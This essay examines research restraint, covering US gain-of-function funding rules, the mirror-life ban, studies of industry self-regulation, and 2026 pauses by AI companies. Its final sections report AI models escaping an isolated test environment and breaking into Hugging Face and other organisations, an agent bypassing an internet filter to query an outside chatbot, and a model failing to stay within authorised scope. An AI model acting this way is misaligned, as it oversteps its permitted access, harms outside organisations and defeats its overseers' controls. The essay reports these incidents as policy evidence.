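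GAO interviewed eight experts. Seven said the research had advanced knowledge of pathogens, though one called the advances incremental. Four said it had helped produce vaccines and treatments, and four disagreed. Part of this disagreement is about what counts as helping. In some of the articles GAO reviewed, the research counted as helping if it added to knowledge that vaccine developers use later, while in others it counted only if it led directly to an approved product.

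It is better to ask whether a safer experiment would have taught the same thing. According to one of the reports GAO reviewed, some of the knowledge can't be obtained any other way. If so, a ban causes a real loss, even if the knowledge takes years to become useful.

There is more agreement about the danger. Most experts accepted that a modified pathogen could escape or be stolen, and some of the literature warned that published methods could help terrorists. In 2001, for example, researchers made a strain of mousepox that could defeat vaccines, raising fears that someone might do the same with smallpox. But GAO's sources identified no illness or outbreak definitely caused by this kind of research. One of the eight experts thought such research had caused COVID-19 "beyond a reasonable doubt". Another considered a laboratory accident possible but found other explanations plausible too.

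The lack of a proven accident can rule out a high risk of disaster, but not a small risk that is still far too large. Suppose, for illustration, that ten laboratories each had a 0.1% chance per year of starting a pandemic. The chance of no pandemic in 15 years would be 0.999^150, or about 86%. But if a pandemic killed ten million people, the expected toll would still be about 100,000 deaths a year.

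### Pauses and reviews, 2014 to 2024

In the autumn of 2014 the US government stopped funding experiments that it expected to make influenza or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS more transmissible or more harmful. A separate policy that year required institutions to review experiments with any of 15 listed agents and toxins if the results could help someone make a weapon.

Whether the funding pause covered an experiment depended on what officials expected the experiment to do. In *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, an opinionated article for the libertarian magazine *Reason*, Britschgi (2025) says that NIH kept funding gain-of-function work on SARS-like coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology during the pause. Health officials have denied that this work met the definition. Either way, the people who decided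 whether the pause covered the research also wanted to fund it.

A review framework replaced the pause in December 2017. It required a department-level panel to weigh the risks and benefits before the health department funded research likely to create or use an enhanced pathogen that could cause a pandemic. Klotz and Koblentz, two members of an arms control group's scientific panel, found the framework's principles reasonable but thought the review process could be stronger.

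By July 2025 NIH had referred only four projects to the panel. Three went ahead after researchers changed them or dropped parts, and the department didn't fund the fourth. NIH told GAO that it supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the agents on the separate weapons-related list. That category is much broader, since most work on a dangerous microbe doesn't try to make it more dangerous, but the comparison gives some idea of how selective the referrals were.

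Britschgi says that the panel let almost everything through without modification. According to the department's record, as reported by GAO, he is wrong about the modifications, but he is right that the panel reviewed very little. Officials may have failed to refer dangerous projects. Researchers may also have dropped the dangerous parts in advance, since the NIH institute for infectious diseases let applicants remove the work that would need departmental review. The number of referrals doesn't show which happened, and GAO criticised the department for publishing too little about its reviews.

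In May 2024 the Biden administration announced a wider policy, though narrower than an earlier proposal, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). COGR, an association of research universities, said the policy vastly expanded the agents and experiments that needed review and put substantial new burdens on researchers. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter controls, gave it an A minus. He told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it was clearer than the old guidance but that he was disappointed the public would not get detailed information about the risky work. Funding agencies would still have decided which experiments needed the toughest review.

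### The executive order and the 40 projects

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for a replacement policy, a broader definition of dangerous gain-of-function research and an end to federal funding for such research in "countries of concern" such as China. The order also suspended experiments already under way in the United States until the new policy was ready. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, while other experts thought its wording was so vague that it could threaten fairly safe studies.

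NIH stopped considering new grants for such work two days after the order. In June it announced that it would suspend existing grants, and in July it suspended 40 projects, ten times as many as the departmental panel had reviewed in seven years.

But many of the projects on the list were odd choices. About half involved tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a *Science* news report. Others studied antibodies against deadly viruses without using the viruses themselves. The list included almost no virology, although viruses had been the main worry since 2011.

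Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers and a fierce critic of gain-of-function research, told Britschgi that NIH's virology staff had failed to report the dangerous projects they oversaw. He said dozens of experiments on SARS, MERS and bird flu viruses met the definition. The tuberculosis projects may have a more innocent explanation, because the definition includes making a microbe resistant to treatment, and drug resistance is a central problem in tuberculosis research. But this doesn't explain why the virus projects were missing.

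Under the order, NIH stopped work that even critics of gain-of-function research considered low-risk, but apparently let much of the work that had prompted the order continue. The effect of a funding condition depends heavily on the officials who decide which grants it covers, and they may know the researchers well and disagree with the policy.

The replacement policy was due on 2 September 2025, but the White House didn't release it until 28 July 2026. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who advised NIH on the drafts until it let him go in August 2025, said the internal arguments were mostly about how much the public would see and whether agencies could bypass the process on national security grounds.

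### What the 2026 policy prohibits

The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". Research falls under this heading if it could have serious consequences for society and if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

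1. making a biological agent more harmful
2. weakening useful immunity to it or the effect of a vaccine
3. making it resist drugs or other treatments, or harder to detect
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
5. changing which species or tissues it can infect
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. recreating an agent that is extinct or eradicated

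The seventh outcome rules out rebuilding the influenza virus of 1918, among others.

Earlier policies worked largely from lists of pathogens. This one covers any microbe or infectious material that can harm a person, animal, plant or other living thing, or damage food, water or equipment. On its face, that includes the viruses that cause the common cold. The main filter is that the social consequences must be serious, such as a surge of patients that stops the health system from working properly, or heavy trade losses in farming. The virologist Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, approves of leaving room for judgement, because no list could cover everything researchers will come up with. But researchers can no longer check whether the policy applies by looking up the name of a microbe.

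A second category, "potential" dangerous research, can still receive federal money after review. It covers the same seven outcomes, but relevant experts need only expect one with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. So an experiment is outside both categories if a dangerous result is highly unlikely, needs review if the chance is non-trivial, and cannot receive federal funding if the chance is substantial. The policy doesn't define these likelihoods with numbers, so experts could disagree about whether a 10% chance is substantial.

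Eligibility for federal money also depends on what a laboratory intends to produce. An ordinary way to test a useful antiviral is to grow a flu virus in the presence of the drug and find out how the virus becomes resistant. But resistance is the third outcome and the laboratory is trying to produce it, so the experiment is ineligible if the resistant strain could do serious damage to society. A footnote says that benefits for medical countermeasures "should be weighed" against the harm. That might allow the experiment to be funded, but it also brings the balancing of risks and benefits back into what the government calls an explicit prohibition.

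The policy's treatment of risk mitigation plans makes the line even harder to follow. Researchers with a potentially dangerous project must write such a plan, but according to the definitions at the end of the policy, the plan is not a way to allow either prohibited or potentially dangerous research. Yet the main table permits potentially dangerous research after review. The drafters should have written what they probably meant, which is that researchers must redesign the experiment until it is no longer dangerous.

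### Review, duties and penalties

A single board will review potentially dangerous projects for every federal funder. Its members will include biologists, biosafety and security specialists, ethicists and law enforcement experts, and the government will publish their names. The board should normally give its recommendation within 90 days, but it can do so within 30 days in a declared emergency or when the research is critical to national security. It must also publish a report on its recommendations every year.

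The review board is an improvement on the 2017 framework, and Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH director, has argued that funding agencies will no longer be able to assess their own work. But the board is less independent than its official title, "independent third-party review body", suggests. The funding agencies set it up, some of its members will be officials, and the funding agency makes the final decision. Britschgi notes that creating a regulator outside the funding department would require an act of Congress.

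The board also depends on other people to send it cases. Before applying for funding, the scientist in charge of a project must state in writing whether it falls into either category. If it may, the scientist and a committee of at least five people at the institution analyse the risks and benefits, and they prepare a fuller assessment if the agency is seriously considering the project. The agency is supposed to catch anything they missed. The board may then audit up to 25% of the statements that a project falls into neither category, but it need not audit any, and even a full 25% audit would miss any given false statement three times out of four.

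If an experiment already under way looks as though it may meet the definition of prohibited research, the scientist must stop at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. Institutions have to train their researchers every year, appoint a contact person and check all their life sciences research, including projects that nobody thinks are risky.

Institutions that take federal money must also look for dangerous research that someone else is funding and report it each year to their main federal funder. This narrows the gap that the Boston University case exposed, since the government would at least learn about such a project, but the policy only "strongly" encourages those institutions to prevent and stop dangerous research that has no federal money in it. Companies and institutes that take no federal money are encouraged to adopt equivalent oversight and warned that failing to do so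 may count against them if they ever apply for federal funding. That may worry a young biotechnology firm that hopes for a grant, but a wealthy one can ignore it. According to a footnote, stopping all such research would take a new statute, and a working group will look into this.

The penalties are severe for those who depend on federal grants. An agency can withdraw current funding and bar the offender from federal life sciences money for up to five years. It can treat a violation by one scientist as a violation by the whole university. It can punish deliberately false statements, but also failure to recognise dangerous research that nobody had expected. Violators may also be liable under the False Claims Act, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*. This liability would reinforce the funding condition.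 The Act lets the government recover three times its losses from someone who knowingly deceives it to obtain money, and it lets insiders sue on the government's behalf for a share.

A university that fails to report a dangerous project could lose its federal life sciences funding for five years, while reporting a harmless one delays its work by a few months. Most universities will probably report too much, so the board could have to read many safe projects before it gets to the dangerous ones.

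### Computer-designed organisms

The White House's policy on high-risk life sciences research exempts purely computational work, even if researchers use it to design new forms of biological agents, unless it involves a foreign person, institution or country that the government has listed as a concern. If a proposal includes plans to make the organism in a laboratory, the usual rules apply. The White House science office will also convene a group to monitor work that combines biology and AI, but the policy does not ban using AI in hazardous biological projects (Nextgov, *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, 2026).

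Limiting the ban on dangerous gain-of-function research to laboratory work makes some sense, because a computer file can't infect anyone. Much useful biology also relies on computer models, and it would be hard to ban only the dangerous ones. But the policy counts dangerous information as a possible harm to society. If someone uses federal money to design a more transmissible virus and publishes the sequence, a privately funded laboratory could try to make it. The designer would not have broken the ban, and it might not apply to the private laboratory.

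### Too loose or too strict

Lipsitch gave the previous policy an A minus but thought much less of the 2026 policy. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) quotes him as saying that the ways of implementing it range "from too permissive to too restrictive". The text supports his description, since an agency could read "substantial risk" narrowly enough to fund nearly everything as potential research, or broadly enough to stop ordinary work on drug resistance.

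Several critics expect it to be too strict. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks the government intends to "put a chill" on all kinds of infectious disease research. She points out that researchers can't always predict an experiment's result, which is why they run it. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) objects that the definitions are broad, the line between prohibited and potential research is ambiguous, and the penalty is high. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP News (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research that could detect and treat disease.

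People who work in infection control are also divided. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), a hospital's director of infection prevention argued that ending the funding would undermine the main defence against new diseases, and a consultant asked which gap another oversight committee was supposed to fill. One plausible gap is that, under the 2017 framework, the agency that paid for the research also decided what the reviewers would see. A third practitioner welcomed the emphasis on oversight and transparency.

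Others complain that the policy is too loose. In a partisan newsletter article, *New Trump Admin Policy Permits Gain-of-Function Experiment Funding Under New Definition*, Fleetwood objects that potential research and computer design remain eligible for federal money. He is right about the text, but he also predicts that taxpayers will go on funding experiments that make pathogens more harmful, which the board is there to prevent. Its decisions will show whether he was right. Ebright's complaint about the 40 projects is more troubling for the government because it concerns how officials behave, which no definition can fix.

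The government argues that some experiments carry risks their benefits can't justify, and that the old system was confusing. ASPR, the health department's preparedness agency, says in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* that the policy replaces several complex and subjective standards with "a single, clear standard", and expects it to restore public trust. Bhattacharya (2026), in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, emphasises the danger to American lives and national security. The policy allows for vaccines, treatments and other essential medical products.

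The argument about risk is serious, especially for experiments like those on bird flu. The claim that the policy is clear is much less convincing, because the microbiologists who have to follow it can't tell where its main boundary lies. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt objective, published criteria for what counts as dangerous, which would help if experts can agree on them.

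Much depends on guidance that agencies have yet to write. One passage of the policy gives them 120 days from its date, until 17 November 2026, but another allows 180 days, until January 2027. The review board is due in the second half of October. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to grant holders, says the suspension will end once both the guidance and the board are in place. Projects that officials had flagged could then go through the new process. In early September NIH still listed those projects as paused, and some researchers had been waiting more than a year for a decision on whether their work was dangerous.

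### Mirror life

Restrictions on mirror life came much faster. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right glove, but life on Earth uses only one form of its main building blocks. A mirror organism would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses and predators that keep bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it.

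In December 2024 a group of scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should create a mirror bacterium without compelling evidence that it would be safe, and they asked funders not to support attempts to make one. At the time, nobody had made one or was close to doing so.

Nineteen months later the United States barred federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms. The ban is one short sentence in a footnote to the first of the seven outcomes in the July 2026 policy. Wain-Hobson called it excellent and thought it matched what many signatories of the warning had in mind.

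The *Science* report that Huxiu translated mentions unnamed scientists who consider a ban premature. They have a reasonable case. A mirror bacterium is still hypothetical, and chemists have good reasons to make individual mirror molecules, some of which could become drugs that the body breaks down slowly. A footnote about "creation" doesn't specify how many steps towards a whole organism a researcher may take, so an anxious university might discourage chemistry that poses no danger.

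A ban disrupts less research if it comes early. By the time the government paused funding for gain-of-function research in 2014, laboratories had built careers on it and the bird flu method had been published. Hardly anyone has to give up work on mirror organisms. The field is small, and some of the people who know most about it asked for restraint. Both are among the conditions that Loke found in successful cases of self-governance. If the danger turns out to be imaginary, the government can lift the restriction by deleting a footnote.

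Like the policy it belongs to, the ban doesn't cover purely computational design or privately funded attempts to build a mirror organism. The main obstacles to such attempts are the difficulty of the task and the unwillingness of the scientists who might be able to do it.

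## Voluntary restraint by AI companies and their staff

Companies build frontier AI mostly with private money, so conditions on research grants give governments little control over them. Since 2023, much of the restraint on these companies has come from voluntary promises that they could withdraw. Other industries have made similar promises, and researchers have measured the results.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

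In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Polls showed that most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so careful firms suffered for the failings of careless ones. In October 1989 the industry's main American trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

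Members accepted ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes set no limits on pollution. They required continuing reductions in waste, but a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each firm assessed its own progress and sent the result to the association, signed by the chief executive. Nobody outside had to check it, and the association hadn't expelled anyone for falling short. Antitrust law, which stops competitors from colluding, often limits the penalties they can impose on each other.

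King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical firms. They used a federal inventory of the toxic emissions that factories must report, covering 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, based on the smallest spill a company must report. This threshold is one pound for the most toxic chemicals, such as arsenic, and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. For each year, they estimated the normal emissions for a factory of a given size and industry, and scored each factory by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate. A firm's score was the average of its factories' scores, weighted by factory size.

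Firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members of Responsible Care when it began. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. The industry's emissions, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half over the ten years, but only non-members sped up their reductions after 1990, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have helped by drawing critical attention to the firms that hadn't joined.

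The evidence that membership slowed firms' improvement is weak. When King and Lenox compared each firm with its own record over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, largely because few firms joined or left. Members may also have appeared to pollute heavily in 1990 because they reported their emissions more carefully. The safer conclusion is that six years of Responsible Care produced no visible benefit among the firms that had promised to improve.

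King and Lenox contrast this with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's safety body, which Joseph Rees judged highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute twice gave the federal regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox therefore suspect that self-regulation needs penalties from "informed outsiders", people independent of the industry who can see how each firm is performing. The chemical industry later moved in this direction. By 2002 it had replaced the codes and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to an industry representative in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his work with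 Lenox played a direct role in improving the programme.

Frontier AI has few leading companies, as nuclear power did, which should make self-regulation easier. But regulation reduced competition between nuclear operators, while AI companies compete fiercely. They also differ from chemical firms in what they stand to lose. King and Lenox point out that pollution hurt chemical firms mainly by damaging their reputation, which a trade association can protect by persuading the public instead of cleaning up. AI executives have a much more personal reason to be careful, but only to the extent that they really believe AI could kill everyone.

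### When self-policing is more than symbolic

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied when American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 followed through on commitments to regulate themselves. Facilities did so more often when regulators closely monitored them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through.

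Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008) describes an earlier paper by the same researchers, which found the same divide in a self-policing programme run by the Environmental Protection Agency. On average, facilities that joined had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators scrutinised them less. But the paper found no evidence of either effect among facilities with problematic histories. Neither study randomly assigned facilities to self-police, so some of those that kept their promises might have behaved just as well without making them.

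The finding about threats is surprising, because King and Lenox wanted more sanctions, and fear of Congress seems to have helped at Asilomar. A possible explanation is that a firm that makes a promise to escape a particular penalty has what it wants as soon as it promises. If inspectors will visit regardless, an empty promise gains the firm little. Ruvinsky, in *Virtue or Else*, emphasizes regulators' "watchful eyes more than their shaking fists", and quotes Short as saying that activists can provide another set of eyes.

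### Promises to stop developing AI

AI companies have made several kinds of promise, and outsiders have had few ways to check them. The table lists the main attempts at restraint up to early October 2026.

| Attempt | Whom it bound | What triggered it | How long it lasted | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Nobody | The release of ever more capable models | At least six months requested, none obtained | Nobody |
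| Anthropic's pause pledge | Anthropic | Dangerous abilities without adequate safeguards | September 2023 to February 2026 | Mainly Anthropic |
| OpenAI's pledge on "critical" risk | OpenAI | A model reaching the company's highest risk level | Until controls improve | Mainly OpenAI |
| Staff letter, July 2026 | Nobody | Fear of AI that designs its successors | No slowdown requested | Nothing to check |
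| OpenAI's summer pauses | OpenAI | The Hugging Face breach | Two weeks for some training, until 28 August for the largest run | Mainly OpenAI |
| Anthropic's pauses | Anthropic | Apparently, breaches by its own models | Several weeks | Mainly Anthropic |
| OpenAI's September pause | OpenAI | An agent that got round limits on internet access | No end date | Mainly OpenAI |
| Embedded evaluators, September 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Amodei's essay | No end date | The evaluators, once they are in place |
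| White House Accord, 29 September 2026 | Six companies, morally but not legally | Signature | No end date | An outside auditor |

The earliest appeal was an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (2023), a charity that works on large-scale risks. It asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 about a week earlier. The signatories wanted to use the time to develop shared safety protocols and independent oversight. No leading company announced a pause. A company that paused would have had no good way to know whether its rivals had too.

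AI companies have adopted safety frameworks, which list the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards required at each level of danger. Anthropic published one in September 2023 and promised to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. OpenAI has pledged to pause development at its highest risk level, "critical", until it can build better controls, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Such promises are easy to make while the danger is distant. Each company also chooses its own levels, runs the tests and interprets the results.

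*Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, would connect the companies' promises. If one company's model failed a test for dangerous abilities, that company would pause the relevant work, and the others would hear about it and pause similar work. They would resume only once they had met certain safety thresholds. The proposal has four versions. Companies could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree with each other to pause, have a single auditor test all their models, or be legally required to test and pause.

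An agreement between companies to slow down is the obvious way to keep a careful one from falling behind, but it may be illegal. Competitors who agree to delay their products are doing roughly what antitrust law exists to prevent, even if their reasons are good. This may be one reason AI companies ask the government to organise a slowdown. A law requiring every company to pause would avoid the antitrust problem, but the restraint would no longer be voluntary.

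In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Its revised framework relies more on published safety plans and risk reports. A Lawfare article on whether AI companies could lawfully agree to pause quotes Anthropic's argument that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. Anthropic also warned that a slowdown could make everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up.

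The argument is reasonable, and it fits the middle range of Grace's race game, where each player does best by matching the other. But a company rarely has a large lead in a close race, so that is when the revised promise is weakest. Anthropic also knew about its competitors when it made the original promise. Rivals have very little reason to rely on a pledge that a company can rewrite when it becomes inconvenient.

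### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Their main worry was AI that helps design its own successors faster than people can understand or control. Nolan reports that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind.

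The letter's signatories called on the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. They did not ask any company to slow down at the time. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that many of them did not want a pause but wanted the option of one later, with support from a third party.

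The wording made the statement easy to sign, and 1,224 people eventually did. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the first day's list in *Pacing the Frontier*. Of its 1,134 signatories, 267 were anonymous, nearly a quarter, even though the letter committed nobody to anything and some of their bosses had signed it. They may have had innocent reasons, but their anonymity suggests that a letter asking for real sacrifices would have attracted fewer signatures.

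Some signatories wanted more than the letter asked for. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, as saying that survival required coordination "to slow down the race". He compared the expected surge in AI abilities to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. His colleague Alex Zhao compared the race to the Manhattan Project and worried that governments afraid of falling behind would tolerate catastrophic risks.

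### The pauses of 2026

The letter came soon after an accident in July. OpenAI was testing two models' hacking skills when they escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its tests. A company can keep a promise to stop when something dangerous happens only if it notices that it has happened.

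OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the more capable of the two models, an internal prototype, and restricted researchers' access to it. Axios reported at the end of July that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its own model training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) states that the company stopped reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on models it was preparing for release, and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

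At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed accidents of its own, in which its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Most of its other work apparently continued.

OpenAI's promise about critical risk also faced a test that summer. On 1 September the company said that GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship, was the first model to reach the critical level for cybersecurity, and it began releasing the model two days later. OpenAI had already paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stronger controls, and it limited the model's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. It can therefore argue that it kept its promise to wait for better controls. But OpenAI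 itself decided when the controls were good enough, and a delay would have cost it money.

Later in September OpenAI paused work again. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* traces this pause to 20 September, when an agent got past a filter during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked it to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, which it defined broadly, and would resume only when confident in additional safeguards. This pause was much broader than those in the summer, and by early October OpenAI had announced no end date.

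OpenAI also shelved the public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

These pauses were voluntary in that no law or regulator is known to have ordered them, but executives had reason to think that officials would impose restrictions if the companies didn't act first. Nolan reports that in the two months before the staff letter, Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of one of its models.

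### Outside evaluators and the White House Accord

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that set out three steps. Companies would first let independent evaluators work inside them and then coordinate on the pace of progress. Finally, countries would cooperate. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Altman agreed with Amodei about pacing and pledged that OpenAI would accept embedded evaluators too, according to the news agency ANI. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied a few days later that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

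Evaluators inside a company might learn that a training run had resumed or that a test had gone badly, which could fix a serious weakness in the earlier promises. They would then be informed, in King and Lenox's sense, but their independence would depend on who pays them, what they may publish and whether the company can ask them to leave. The commitment could also end as easily as Anthropic's pause pledge did. Amodei's second step requires rivals to cooperate.

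On 29 September Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. He said he would name someone to oversee it, and on the same day he vowed never to "stifle" AI.

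The Accord makes an important improvement on the original Responsible Care programme by requiring an outside auditor to examine what the companies do. Like Responsible Care, it has no explicit penalty. If an auditor finds a serious problem and the company disagrees, the auditor's main means of pressure is probably publicity. King and Lenox also warned that a common standard can make poor performers look like good ones. All six companies can now say that they signed the Accord, so outsiders will be able to distinguish between them only if the auditors publish findings about each company.

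The companies also have different records, and Short and Toffel's results suggest that the Accord will work best at those that were already fairly careful and least well at those that have repeatedly broken rules. That would be a poor result for AI if one careless company could cause a catastrophe.

### Whether disapproval can outweigh money

Sceptics of norms in AI argue that companies train large models because customers want to use them, and that disapproval of researchers doesn't reduce this demand. If one company stopped, another would take its customers and probably make the same discoveries soon afterwards, since many different approaches to AI have worked. On this view, only a complete freeze could slow progress by more than a month or two. Others reply that disapproval can be useful even if it doesn't stop a field. If a tenth of researchers refused to build the largest models, companies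 would have fewer people to do it and might take longer.

In 2026, companies under intense commercial pressure paused valuable work, and OpenAI gave up a planned release, which refutes the strongest version of the sceptics' argument. But disapproval alone had achieved very little. The 2023 letter did not lead to a pause, and Anthropic abandoned its pledge in early 2026 when keeping it seemed likely to make the company fall behind its competitors. The pauses came after AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers.

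By then the commercial incentives had changed too. A company whose models attack strangers may face lawsuits, nervous customers and angry officials. A model that exceeds its authority is also a defective product, because businesses don't want an agent that ignores instructions running in their systems. OpenAI may well have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra out of concern for the public, but it would have had good reasons to shelve it anyway. None of the pauses was clearly a case of a company giving up a profitable, reliable and legally safe model because people in the field thought nobody should build it, which would be better evidence for the power of norms.

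The length of the pauses also fits the commercial explanation. In the comments on *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal from May 2026, one reader compared companies on an index that combines many tests of AI ability. The leading model scored 160, and the best models from Meta and xAI scored 155 and 154. The frontier was rising by about 13.6 points a year, so a gap of five or six points would take roughly four or five months to close. The commenter's own estimate was two to five months. A company with that lead can stop for a few weeks and still be ahead, but it would probably lose its lead in the six-month pause that the 2023 signatories wanted.

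OpenAI's September pause could become a harder test of voluntary restraint because it has no end date. Its rivals did not wait, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, according to Reuters, two days after the incident to which Press Trust of India traced the pause. If OpenAI stays stopped for several months while competitors overtake it, that will be much stronger evidence against the sceptics. If it resumes as soon as it has fixed the filter, the pause will look more like a shutdown for repairs.

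Norms may still have mattered. OpenAI could have responded to the breach by patching its test environment and carrying on. Years of warnings, safety frameworks and staff concern about losing control plausibly made a pause a familiar option for executives, and one that was easier to explain to investors. This is hard to prove, because nobody can observe the same breach at a company whose staff had never heard these arguments.

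### Conditional pledges

A researcher who wants to slow AI may reasonably think that resigning would achieve nothing, since the company would hire someone else. A conditional pledge is meant to solve this problem by binding signatories only once enough others have signed.

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a pledge that individual employees could sign whatever their companies decide. Signatories would promise to stop work on making AI more capable for at least K months if at least N employees at every frontier laboratory signed. During that time they could take a holiday or unpaid leave, walk out against company policy, or come to work and do only safety research. The provisional list of laboratories is OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The proposal leaves K and N open and suggests surveying employees first to find out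 which version of the pledge, if any, they would accept.

People would sign with their real names and prove where they worked, but the organisers would keep the names secret unless the condition was met. A website would show how many people had signed at each laboratory, without naming the laboratories. Signatories could then see when the condition was close to being met and prepare for it. They would also need a way to withdraw, especially if they changed jobs.

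Suppose a researcher loses c by walking out, and gains B if the walkout is big enough to slow the field but nothing if it is smaller. A researcher who walks out alone therefore loses c. The pledge takes effect only if enough others sign, so a signer gets B − c if they do and loses nothing if they don't. Anyone who values the slowdown more than their own sacrifice can therefore sign without fear of being left to act alone.

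Researchers are still tempted to let others make the sacrifice. Let B be the value a researcher places on the slowdown, c the personal sacrifice if the pledge takes effect, t the chance that it takes effect if the researcher signs, and s the chance that this one signature is decisive. Signing adds sB to the expected benefit and tc to the expected sacrifice, so it is worthwhile only if sB is greater than tc. If the pledge has an even chance of taking effect and one signature has a 1% chance of being decisive, B must be more than 50 times c. A researcher who thinks that a slowdown might save billions of lives could easily value it that highly. A mildly worried researcher would probably not sign and would hope that colleagues do.

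Requiring signatures at every laboratory reassures people that their rivals will stop too, but it lets the staff of any one laboratory block the whole plan. If each of the seven laboratories had an independent 80% chance of reaching N signatures, all seven would reach it only about 21% of the time. Leaving out the two Chinese companies would raise this to about 33%, but American staff might then refuse to sign. The chances wouldn't be independent, since rising numbers at one laboratory could encourage people at another to sign. A single value of N also makes little sense for organisations of very different sizes, because a hundred people might be a large part of one research team and a small part of another.

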